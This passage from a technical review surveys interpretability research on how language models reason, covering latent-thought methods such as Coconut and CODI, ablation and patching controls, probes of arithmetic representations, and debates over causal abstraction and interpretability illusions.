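Other studies suggest that good reasoning may have no single shape. *Beyond Scalars* (2026) reports that curvature varies little in structured tasks and much more in open-ended ones. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) looked for a direction that predicts whether a chain of thought will end in the right answer, and found that the signal depends on the kind of step, such as making a plan or recalling a fact. A single direction seems to work only among steps of the same kind.

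### Acting on the path

Geometry can still help predict failures. *Geometry of Divergence* (2026) tracked models through multi-turn conversations and found that failures tended to involve reversals of direction and states that settled too early. Using these signs to decide when the model should reason longer raised its success rate on τ-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks, from 24.1% to 39.6% and cut token use by 11.2%. The intervention changed how much the model reasoned without directly editing its hidden states, so the result shows that the signs predict failure but not that the shape of the path causes it.

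Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, adjusted the outputs of attention heads while a model solved problems. They first generated several solutions to each of many training problems and compared each head's outputs in correct and incorrect solutions. PCA on the differences gave a few "error directions" for each head, along which incorrect solutions tend to differ from correct ones. While the model solves a new problem, the method checks selected heads at every token. If a head's output has moved unusually far along its error directions, the method moves the component along those directions back towards the average for correct solutions and leaves the rest of the output unchanged.

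With the new method, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 47.8% to 53.0%, or 26 more problems solved. Its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.4% on one code-writing benchmark, from 56.2% to 57.4% on another, and from 86.0% to 86.7% on simpler maths problems. The best fixed steering method reached 50.6% on MATH-500, solving 12 fewer problems than the new method, a difference that could be due to chance.

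These gains are causal evidence that the outputs of some attention heads affect whether written reasoning succeeds. They provide little evidence about curved paths, because Li and colleagues' "manifold" is a flat subspace and the correction pulls every state towards the same average at every step of the reasoning. The method would work equally well if correct solutions formed a shapeless cloud with errors off to one side.

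## Models that reason in hidden states instead of words

When a model writes out a chain of thought, only the chosen token becomes the next input, and the rest of the last-layer state is not fed back. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduce Coconut (from "chain of continuous thought"), which feeds the last-layer state straight back into the model as the next input. The model therefore turns each latent thought directly into the next, which it doesn't do with the states along ordinary text, so latent thoughts are a good place to look for reasoning as movement between states.

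### Feeding a state back in

Normally, the input at position $t+1$ is the vector the model looks up for the chosen token, $e(x_{t+1})$. Coconut instead uses the last-layer state at position $t$, $h_t^{(L)}$. This works because both vectors have the same number of dimensions, 768 in GPT-2 small. Special markers show where these latent thoughts begin and end, and the number of thoughts is usually fixed in advance. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so a calculation that runs through six latent thoughts can be up to 84 layers deep.

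Models don't learn to use latent thoughts from questions and answers alone. When Hao and colleagues trained a model this way on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its accuracy was 14.4%, slightly below the 16.5% of a model without latent thoughts. They therefore trained in stages, starting with fully written solutions. Latent thoughts then replaced the first written step, then the first two, and so on until only the answer remained in words. The loss covered only the remaining text, so the latent thoughts were trained to help predict that text, not to reproduce the steps they replaced.

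CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains one model on two tasks together. In the teacher task, the model writes out its reasoning, and in the student task, it answers after a few latent thoughts. Training minimizes a weighted sum of the losses on the two tasks and a third loss that penalizes differences between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at one key token.

### The evidence for search and for stored sums

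Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. Each puzzle has statements such as "Every yumpus is a rempus", and the model has to chain together up to six of them while avoiding several dead ends. GPT-2 answered 97.0% of the puzzles correctly with Coconut and 77.5% when it wrote out its reasoning.

To see what the thoughts contained, Hao and colleagues switched the model back to writing after one or two thoughts and recorded the probability of each category it might name next. In one puzzle, Alex belongs to four categories. After one thought, the most probable category was "lempus" (0.33). After two, it was "rorpus" (0.87), which is reached through "grimpus", not "lempus". They concluded that the thoughts carry out a breadth-first search, which follows all branches to one depth before going deeper.

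One claim is that latent thoughts work as a scratchpad for arithmetic problems. If we multiply the hidden state at a latent thought by the unembedding matrix, as the model does when it writes a token, the most probable tokens are often intermediate results. Hao and colleagues noticed this in Coconut, and Shen and colleagues noticed it in CODI.

Hao and colleagues' comparisons already gave reason to doubt the search. When they kept the staged training but replaced the thoughts with fixed "pause" tokens, GPT-2 still scored 96.6% on ProsQA, and with nothing in place of the thoughts it scored 95.5%. On GSM8K, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 24.1% for pause tokens. So the loop seems to matter for arithmetic, while on ProsQA nearly all of the gain over written reasoning comes from the staged training.

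Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, add that the switch back to writing is weak evidence, because most training stages teach Coconut to continue in words after some latent thoughts. They also cite a finding that models trained from scratch with latent thoughts search ProsQA's branches in parallel, whereas pretrained models that learn latent thoughts later do not. So a network can learn this kind of search, but Coconut's GPT-2 may not have. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that Coconut's reasoning pattern collapsed at test time and could not be checked systematically until Coconut's training was modified.

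### Controls without the loop

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained GPT-2 small with Coconut and with CODI, separately for ProsQA and GSM8K. They compared these models with two controls:

- The pause control has Coconut's staged training but no feedback loop. Its six extra positions receive learned vectors that are the same for every question.
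- Mixed-stage Coconut has the loop, but 30% of its training steps come from a stage other than the current one.

They also examined GPT-2 without further training and GPT-2 trained on written reasoning.

If the loop drives a search, signs of search should be stronger in Coconut than in the pause control. The table shows the share of puzzles in which the most probable next category led to the answer.

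| Latent thoughts so far | Coconut | Pause control | Mixed-stage Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1% | 64.9% | 90.7% |
| 2 | 63.2% | 71.6% | 89.1% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 88.6% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 92.9% | 97.3% | 70.9% |

The pause control shows the same improvement without any feedback. Its probabilities also concentrate on fewer categories at about the same rate. Mixed-stage Coconut, which has the feedback loop, shows the reverse trend.

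The reversal probably reflects which steps each model can still write. After one thought, Coconut gave all the candidate categories together less than 1% of its probability, while mixed-stage Coconut gave them 97%. By the end of its training, Coconut had gone a long time without writing the early steps of a solution, whereas mixed-stage Coconut had continued to practice them. If so, the spread of Coconut's probability across the categories after one thought covers only a tiny part of its output and is weak evidence about whether the model is searching.

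The scratchpad test has a similar result. The table shows how often the tokens decoded at the thought positions included an intermediate result of the problem.

| GPT-2 model | Positions with an intermediate result | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Written reasoning | 28.2% | 41.9% |
| Pause control | 62.1% | 26.4% |
| Coconut | 45.4% | 35.7% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 42.1% | 30.8% |
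| CODI | 41.5% | 41.8% |

The pause control has the most readable thoughts and the lowest accuracy of any trained model. CODI's rates alternate between high and low from one position to the next (75.1%, 0.5%, 73.0%, 0.4%), which could mean that it stores a result at one step and calculates at the next. But the rates for the model trained on written reasoning also alternate (51.6%, 7.1%, 40.6%, 10.3%), although that model was never trained with latent thoughts.

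These controls show that readable numbers aren't evidence that the loop produced them. The comparisons don't show that the decoded numbers are useless, since the pause control may well calculate intermediate results in parallel at its extra positions.

### Removing the thoughts

Aswal and colleagues then removed all the latent thoughts at test time and measured accuracy again.

| GPT-2 model | ProsQA | Thoughts removed | GSM8K | Thoughts removed |
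|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

Coconut doesn't need its thoughts to solve ProsQA, the task for which Hao and colleagues proposed that the thoughts carry out a search. But on GSM8K, removing the thoughts turned 391 of Coconut's 1,319 answers from right to wrong and 21 from wrong to right.

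Oddly, mixed-stage Coconut does better on GSM8K without its latent thoughts (39.1%), probably because it goes back to writing out its reasoning. Its training stages include one with fully written solutions, and its score is close to the 41.9% of the model trained only on written reasoning. This would also explain why its accuracy drops on ProsQA without latent thoughts, since written reasoning does worse there (79.0%) than latent thoughts. Checking what the model writes when it has no latent thoughts would show whether this explanation is right.

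### Why removal and patching can disagree

A model that can manage without its thoughts may still use them when they are present. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran the model on one question and patched in states from another question with a different answer. They measured how much of the difference between the two outputs (as KL divergence) the patch removed. On GSM8K, based on the average divergences, patching all of Coconut's thoughts removed about 69% of the difference and patching the whole prompt removed 52%. On ProsQA, the thoughts removed 7% and the prompt 90%.

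Patching and deleting the thoughts give consistent results for Coconut, but not for mixed-stage Coconut on GSM8K, where patching them removed 64% of the difference even though deleting them raised accuracy.

Such conflicts can arise when a model has several routes to an answer. Suppose the route through the thoughts adds 4 to an answer's score and a direct route from the prompt adds 3. Normally the correct answer scores 7. Removing the thoughts still leaves it ahead, 3 to 0, so they seem not to matter. But if the thoughts come from another question, that question's answer scores 4 and beats the correct answer, which scores only 3. A model may also have a backup route that it uses only when the thoughts are missing, as mixed-stage Coconut probably does when it writes out its reasoning.

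### Finding the directions that matter most

A latent thought in GPT-2 has 768 numbers, and the answer may depend on only some combinations of them. Aswal and colleagues used gradients to look for these combinations. For each question, the gradient of the loss at a thought points in the direction where a small change would affect the loss most. They stacked the gradients for all questions into a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the fewest perpendicular directions that hold at least 95% of the total squared length. For example, the gradients (3, 0, 0), (−2, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0) have a total squared length of 13.25, of which 13, or 98%, lies along the first axis, so one direction is enough.

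If the columns of $B$ are the chosen directions, the intervention is

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,BB^\top h$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ deletes the part of the thought that lies along these directions, and setting $\alpha = 10$ makes that part ten times as large. As a baseline, the researchers did the same with an equal number of random directions.

| GPT-2 model | Sensitive directions, ProsQA | Sensitive directions, GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy | Sensitive part deleted | Random part deleted |
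|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 12 | 127 | 35.7% | 9.2% | 34.6% |
| Mixed-stage Coconut | 16 | 122 | 30.8% | 9.9% | 28.9% |
| CODI | 33 | 36 | 41.8% | 35.7% | 41.6% |
| Pause control | 16 | 142 | 26.4% | 23.6% | 26.4% |

Deleting the sensitive part of Coconut's thoughts, about a sixth of the directions, hurts its accuracy on GSM8K almost as much as removing the thoughts entirely. Mixed-stage Coconut's accuracy falls by 21 points when the sensitive part is deleted but rises by 8 when the thoughts are removed, so the model relies on the thoughts when it has them. In CODI, deleting the sensitive part lowers accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 16 for removing the thoughts, which suggests that much of their influence comes from outside that part.

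On ProsQA, deleting the sensitive part changed almost no answers. Multiplying it by 100 changed 34.4% of Coconut's answers, versus 1.2% for random directions, even though the random change was larger: 12 random directions hold about 12% of a thought's length on average, and the sensitive ones hold 2.6%. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, and that even thoughts the model doesn't need can steer it. But the amplified part is more than twice as long as the original thought, and multiplying by 10 changed only 0.2% of answers. The experiment shows that the model could respond to such a signal, but it is weak evidence that Coconut's thoughts normally affect its answers on ProsQA.

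### Do influential thoughts move differently?

Aswal and colleagues next tried to predict each thought from the ones before it. For Coconut, CODI and the pause control on ProsQA, copying the previous thought worked about as well as any trained predictor, so the thoughts barely change from one step to the next. On GSM8K, a small neural network clearly beat copying for Coconut and CODI.

The sensitive directions also changed more from thought to thought on GSM8K than on ProsQA. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical), the overlap between successive thoughts' sensitive subspaces was 0.97 on ProsQA and 0.51 on GSM8K for Coconut, and 0.90 and 0.27 for CODI. The researchers conclude that thoughts with little influence stay nearly still, while influential ones follow a more structured path.

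CODI's path on GSM8K seems to swing back and forth. The average similarity is 0.35 over all pairs of thoughts but 0.27 for neighbouring pairs, so thoughts further apart are more alike on average. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise finds that CODI's thoughts settle into two modes and move between them, while Coconut's stay spread out.

Movement between hidden states can be mistaken for reasoning. In mixed-stage Coconut on ProsQA, the step number accounts for 99.1% of the variance in the thoughts. In a PCA plot, the thoughts move from one cluster to the next along nearly the same path for every puzzle, so that movement can't be what solves the puzzle. Any information about the particular puzzle has to be in the remaining 0.9% of the variance or outside the thoughts.

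### The same tests on Llama

Aswal and colleagues acknowledge that geometry no longer tracked influence when they repeated the experiments on Llama 3.2 1B, which has about ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Removing the thoughts had no effect on ProsQA, where every model with thought positions scored above 99%. On GSM8K, it lowered scores from 33.2% to 12.1% for Coconut, from 44.6% to 23.5% for CODI and from 26.8% to 3.9% for the pause control. Yet Coconut's thoughts on GSM8K were almost static, with a subspace similarity of 0.93, and the pause control's sensitive directions shifted substantially on ProsQA, where its thoughts weren't needed.

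The scratchpad pattern did not hold up either. CODI's regular alternation disappeared, and intermediate results appeared at 30.2% of its positions, compared with 30.7% in Llama without any latent training. Mixed-stage Coconut had the highest accuracy of the latent models, 51.7%, but the least readable thoughts, with intermediate results at 9.0% of positions. The pause control again showed the same signs of search.

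Patching all of Coconut's thoughts on GSM8K reduced the difference between outputs by only about 20%, although removing them lowered its score by 21 points. One possible reason is that removal takes away the content of the thoughts and also puts the model in a format that it no longer handles well.

### The case for structured, steerable thoughts

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of three larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and argue that the models' latent thoughts are compressed reasoning steps.

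Part of their evidence concerns the content of the latent thoughts. Applying a linear map from the thoughts to the hidden states of the matching written steps raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61 compared with using the thoughts unchanged. When they decoded the thoughts into tokens, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

They also changed the thoughts. Removing all of them altered 10.7% of answers, and a small edit to one early thought that kept its length the same altered up to 24.1%. Replacing one question's whole series of thoughts with another's shifted the output towards the other question's answer in 48.3% of cases, versus 30.0% for written reasoning. They then adjusted the thoughts while the models solved new problems, for example by moving them towards the states that the linear map predicts. Five kinds of adjustment, tested on both methods, three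 models and four benchmarks, improved accuracy in all 120 comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

The strongest evidence is that these gains are consistent, which is hard to explain if the thoughts have no effect on the answers. But the strength of each adjustment can be tuned, so small gains are convincing only if the researchers chose the settings without using the test questions. One adjustment also follows the gradient that makes the correct answer more likely, so it can't be used on a new question whose answer is unknown.

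Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Keeping only the first thought still altered 8.7% of answers, not much less than removing every thought, which is weak support for Chang and colleagues' claim that early thoughts are "causal hubs". Transplanted thoughts changed the final answer only 2.5% of the time, and shifted the model towards the other answer in about half of cases, which could be chance. The researchers also trained a function to fall at every step from question to answer, and it did so in 99.0% of cases. They interpret this as a descent towards the solution, but a function that depended only on the step number would do the same. None of these tests includes a model without the feedback loop, so they don't conflict with Aswal and colleagues' results. Latent thoughts can be steerable even if their structure doesn't come from the loop.

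Seddik and Fard (2026), in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, set a stricter standard. A latent thought that replaces some written reasoning should leave the probabilities of all later text unchanged, drop irrelevant details of the question, differ between answers with different meanings, and not depend on how the model words an answer. None of the six methods they audited met all four conditions. Three that need no training failed every one, while trained methods were generally better at replacing the text. In models that handle images, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize*, found that answers largely bypassed the latent thoughts, so they changed the training to force visual information through them.

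Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, examined thoughts one at a time in Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters. Setting a single thought to zero changed 10 to 20% of GSM8K answers in several models, and the middle thoughts often mattered most. On yes-or-no questions, the models' output probabilities favoured one answer from early on, but a different readout showed support for both answers until the last thought. That lingering support could be parallel search, or information that the model no longer uses.

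They also measured how zeroing one thought changed what they could decode at each later one. In written reasoning, each step mainly affected the next. Latent thoughts often affected steps beyond the next one, and in Coconut early thoughts tended to affect the last one directly. This is possible because attention gives every thought access to all earlier ones. A vector of zeros never occurs in normal use, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. But if the pattern is right, a path drawn through the thoughts in order leaves out many of the connections that matter for the answer.

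## What interventions on hidden states can prove

For latent thoughts, removing a state and patching it sometimes led to opposite conclusions about whether the model relied on it. Such conflicts are easier to interpret if we separate the claims an experiment might support. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) distinguish four such claims in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*: that a probe can decode a quantity from the hidden states, that the states form a particular shape, that the shape corresponds to this quantity rather than a related one, and that the model's output depends on the shape.

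They tested all four claims on GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, using addition and multiplication of numbers from 0 to 99. For problems the model answered correctly, they examined the hidden states at the final "=" sign at five layers, looking for 108 quantities such as digits, carries and partial products. Some of these quantities are closely related, which makes them hard to tell apart in hidden states. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the product 3 × 7 = 21 determines both the last digit, 1, and the carry, 2.

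### Can a probe decode the quantity?

For each quantity, Kumar and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each value and found the directions along which the averages differed. They kept the directions that beat 99% of 1,000 random reshufflings of the values. At least one direction passed in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, layer and quantity. For the 12 quantities most central to written arithmetic, at least one passed in 179 of 180 combinations.

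However, 78% to 91% of pairs of quantities had subspaces that overlapped more than expected by chance. A single pair of unusually close directions counted as overlap, and some overlap is unavoidable when one quantity is a function of another. Still, a successful probe for the carry may only be detecting the digits that determine it. An accurate probe can also miss the direction that matters, as it did in the small model that Hindupur and colleagues trained to find the largest number.

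### Does it have the claimed shape?

Kumar and colleagues next compared six named shapes with a smooth curve that doesn't repeat. The shapes included a line, a circle, a helix, a torus (a product of two circles) and a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes steadily). They scored each shape by its Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of the observed states given that shape, averaged over the possible ways to place it in the space. In 338 comparisons, one shape scored clearly higher than the others, and that shape was always the ribbon or the torus.

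This doesn't establish that the states lie on a ribbon. The ribbon has five adjustable features, the torus has four, and the other shapes have at most three. The evidence score penalizes features that don't help, but hundreds of problems per digit make the average states so precise that even a slight departure from a plain helix can favour a shape with more features. The true shape may also be missing from the list.

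### Does the shape belong to this quantity alone?

The researchers listed related quantities in advance, removed their subspaces from the states and fitted the shapes again. They called a shape "owned" if its fit then improved relative to the smooth curve's, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 cases, 19% counted as owned and the rest as inherited. Many cases repeat the same measurement with the states rescaled or adjusted, so they aren't independent. The shapes for carries and answer digits were always inherited.

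The arithmetic makes this result almost inevitable for the last digit of a product. The digit is 1 when the two numbers' last digits multiply to 1, 21 or 81, so the average state for the digit 1 is a weighted average of the average states for those three products. Removing the subspace for the product therefore also removes the differences between the digits' average states, even if the model has a direction devoted to the digit alone. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the removal can produce false "inherited" verdicts. The rule also counts a shape as inherited even if it keeps 99% of its lead. The models may have a separate representation in these cases, even though the probes can't establish one.

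### Does the model use it?

For the last question, Kumar and colleagues replaced the part of the hidden state inside a subspace with its average. Across the 1,330 cases, this lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 percentage points for the full probe subspace and 7.7 points for the directions the shape occupies (at most five).

The effect depended strongly on the layer. At layer 4, removing the subspaces for the central quantities changed average accuracy by less than two points, even though nearly all of these quantities were decodable there. This is probably because later attention layers bring the numbers to the "=" sign anyway. At the middle layer of GPT-J, the same intervention lowered addition accuracy by 53 points.

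Owned and inherited shapes affected the output about equally often, in 41% and 42% of cases. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests.

The fourth test is more about directions than shape, since removing a subspace destroys any arrangement inside it. As a control, the researchers removed random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. But five random directions out of 4,096 hold only about 0.1% of the variance on average, so the control disturbs the state much less than the test does.

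### Matching a network to an algorithm

To learn what a model does with a quantity, researchers can compare the network with a proposed algorithm. In the theory of causal abstraction, a network implements an algorithm if matching interventions on the two give matching results. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, $x + y + z$. The hypothesis is that it first stores $S = x + y$ at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. The test for $S$ is whether

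$$N^{L \leftarrow a'}(a) = C^{S \leftarrow a'}(a)$$

for every pair of inputs $a$ and $a'$. The left side is the network's output for $a$ when a patch gives $L$ the state it has for $a'$. The right side is the algorithm's output for $a$ when $S$ takes the value it has for $a'$.

Their example uses $a = (1, 2, 3)$ and $a' = (4, 5, 6)$, for which the algorithm gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. But a network that stored $x + z$ or $y + z$ at $L$ would also output 12. Changing the source to (4, 7, 9) separates these possibilities:

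| Quantity stored at $L$ | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 9 | 9 |
| $y$ | 9 | 11 |
| $z$ | 9 | 12 |
| $x + y$ | 12 | 14 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 17 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 20 |

The result from a single pair can therefore be misleading, and correct answers don't guarantee a high success rate over many pairs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network with two true-or-false inputs that gives the right answer for all four combinations but matches the proposed algorithm on only 26 of 32 interventions (81.25%).

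Even a perfect success rate does not prove that $L$ holds the sum of $x$ and $y$. If $L$ holds the two numbers separately, the patch copies both and the output is still 14. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, met this problem when they trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. At every layer, they found a subspace that behaved as if it held the complete sum, with a perfect success rate. But up to layer 4 they could also change each number separately, which suggests that the model had not added them yet and that the subspace contained everything that affected the answer.

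Between layers 4 and 11, no partial sum matched the model perfectly. The best match was $x + y$, probably because the causal mask lets the model use $x$ but not $z$ when it processes $y$. Pîslar and colleagues therefore use different algorithms to describe different inputs and leave some inputs unexplained, which makes their account more accurate for the inputs it covers.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

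Distributed alignment search assumes that each variable occupies a flat subspace. If models represent some quantities along curves, it seems natural to allow nonlinear maps too. The researcher would apply an invertible map $\phi$ to the hidden state, replace some of the resulting coordinates with those from the source prompt, and apply $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back to a hidden state.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, if $\phi$ can be any invertible map, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. Passing the test therefore doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. The assumptions include that different inputs give different states at every layer, and that every answer remains reachable from every layer.

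The sum of three numbers shows why. Since each input has its own state, $\phi$ can label each state with its value of $x + y$, whether or not the network ever computes it. After the patch from (4, 7, 9) into (1, 2, 3), $\phi^{-1}$ can send the new combination of labels to a state that already produces 14. In that case the map does the addition, and the network only outputs the result.

Flexible maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Anna and Ben went out. Ben gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks the recipient. Flexible maps perfectly matched this algorithm to Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

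Sutter and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data, or that it will work on new inputs. Their maps worked on unseen sentences, but failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. They suggest using linear maps when there is independent reason to think a feature is linear, though they admit they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linearity. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network would show how much of the match comes from the map.

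The problem is smaller when researchers choose the map without looking at which interventions succeed. For example, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their curve of weekdays to average hidden states before steering along it, so the fitting was unlikely to build the task into the curve.

Restricting the maps still doesn't make an explanation unique. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, which Sutter and colleagues cite, reports that many algorithms can match the same network. Further interventions can narrow the choice. In the sum example, being able to change $x$ alone at $L$ would be evidence that the numbers are still separate there. If two explanations agree about every possible intervention, choosing between them doesn't change what we would predict.

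### Patches through inactive pathways

Linear maps can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network that copies its input using three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, the neurons have values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third. Only the third neuron passes the input to the output, because the first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0, although changing it would change the output.

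Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$. The states differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the component of this difference along the chosen direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. The patched state is therefore $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch succeeds without changing the neuron that normally carries the signal. Because the states differ in the first neuron, the patch activates the second, which is normally inactive.

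Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the task of naming the recipient. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction among the feed-forward neurons of layer 8. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. These 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 independent directions among them have no effect on the outputs. When the researchers removed the part of their direction that had no effect, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. In the residual stream, patching along a direction reduced the preference by 141%, or by 128% after the same kind of removal, and patching the full residual stream reduced it by 124%. A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

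In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They see such directions as reflecting how networks spread information over many neurons. They also argue that even the third neuron in the small network would fail the removal test. The part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5.

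That calculation used a vector shorter than 1, but the patching formula requires a direction of length 1. With $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt5$, the output is 5, so the third neuron passes the removal test after all. The misleading direction also passes, because its effective part points the same way, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in a network with a single output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the effective space has hundreds of dimensions.

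Wu and colleagues' stronger objection is to the GPT-2 result, where the feed-forward direction changed the predicted name only 4.2% of the time. They consider this a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a partial shift matters when several components contribute to an answer. Wu and colleagues also criticize a second experiment, on factual knowledge, because each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts.

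The two groups agree that patches in the residual stream work much better here, with success rates of about 75% and 70%. Makelov and colleagues explain that every update at a token position passes through the residual stream, so earlier signals at that position can't bypass the patch. This makes a misleading result less likely but doesn't rule it out. A result may be misleading if a direction works much better than the whole state containing it, as Qwen's direction for the first number did.

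### States the model never produces

The small network only produces states of the form $(x, 0, x)$, so no input produces the patched state $(3, 2, 1)$. Something similar happened in GPT-2, where the feed-forward block's output normally depends only weakly on the order of the names but differed strongly between the two orders after the patch.

Some unusual states are harmless. Changing $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 0, 1)$ also creates an impossible state, but the output stays at 1. Changing the second neuron by only 0.5 doubles the output. Whether an unusual state is a problem therefore depends on whether it is unusual in directions that affect later layers, so its total distance from normal states is a poor guide. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their random subspaces don't control for distance from normal states.

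A better control is to look for a real input whose state matches the patched state in the relevant directions. Copying a whole state from another prompt also helps, although that state may not fit with the unpatched states at other positions. Without such a check, a patch shows how later layers can respond to a state that may never occur in normal use.

### Sufficiency, necessity and generalization

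A successful patch is evidence that changing the patched part of the hidden state is enough to change the output as predicted. The main control is an equally large change in other directions that vary about as much in normal use. Researchers also need to check that the patch doesn't depend on a pathway that is normally inactive.

A feature is necessary if the model can't do the task without it. Testing this requires removing the feature and comparing the damage with that from removing something of similar size. If accuracy doesn't fall, the feature may still matter in normal use, because other components sometimes take over when one stops working. Kumar and colleagues point out that establishing necessity would require removing every representation of the quantity at once. Training new probes after the removal, including at other positions and later layers, can reveal copies that the intervention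 missed.

Generalization means that the same mechanism operates on inputs unlike those used to find it. A random train-test split is a weak control, since Sutter and colleagues' maps worked on new sentences but failed on new names. But a harder test set doesn't replace the other controls. Makelov and colleagues tested their feed-forward direction in GPT-2 on new names, objects and sentence templates, and its effect still came mostly from the inactive pathway.
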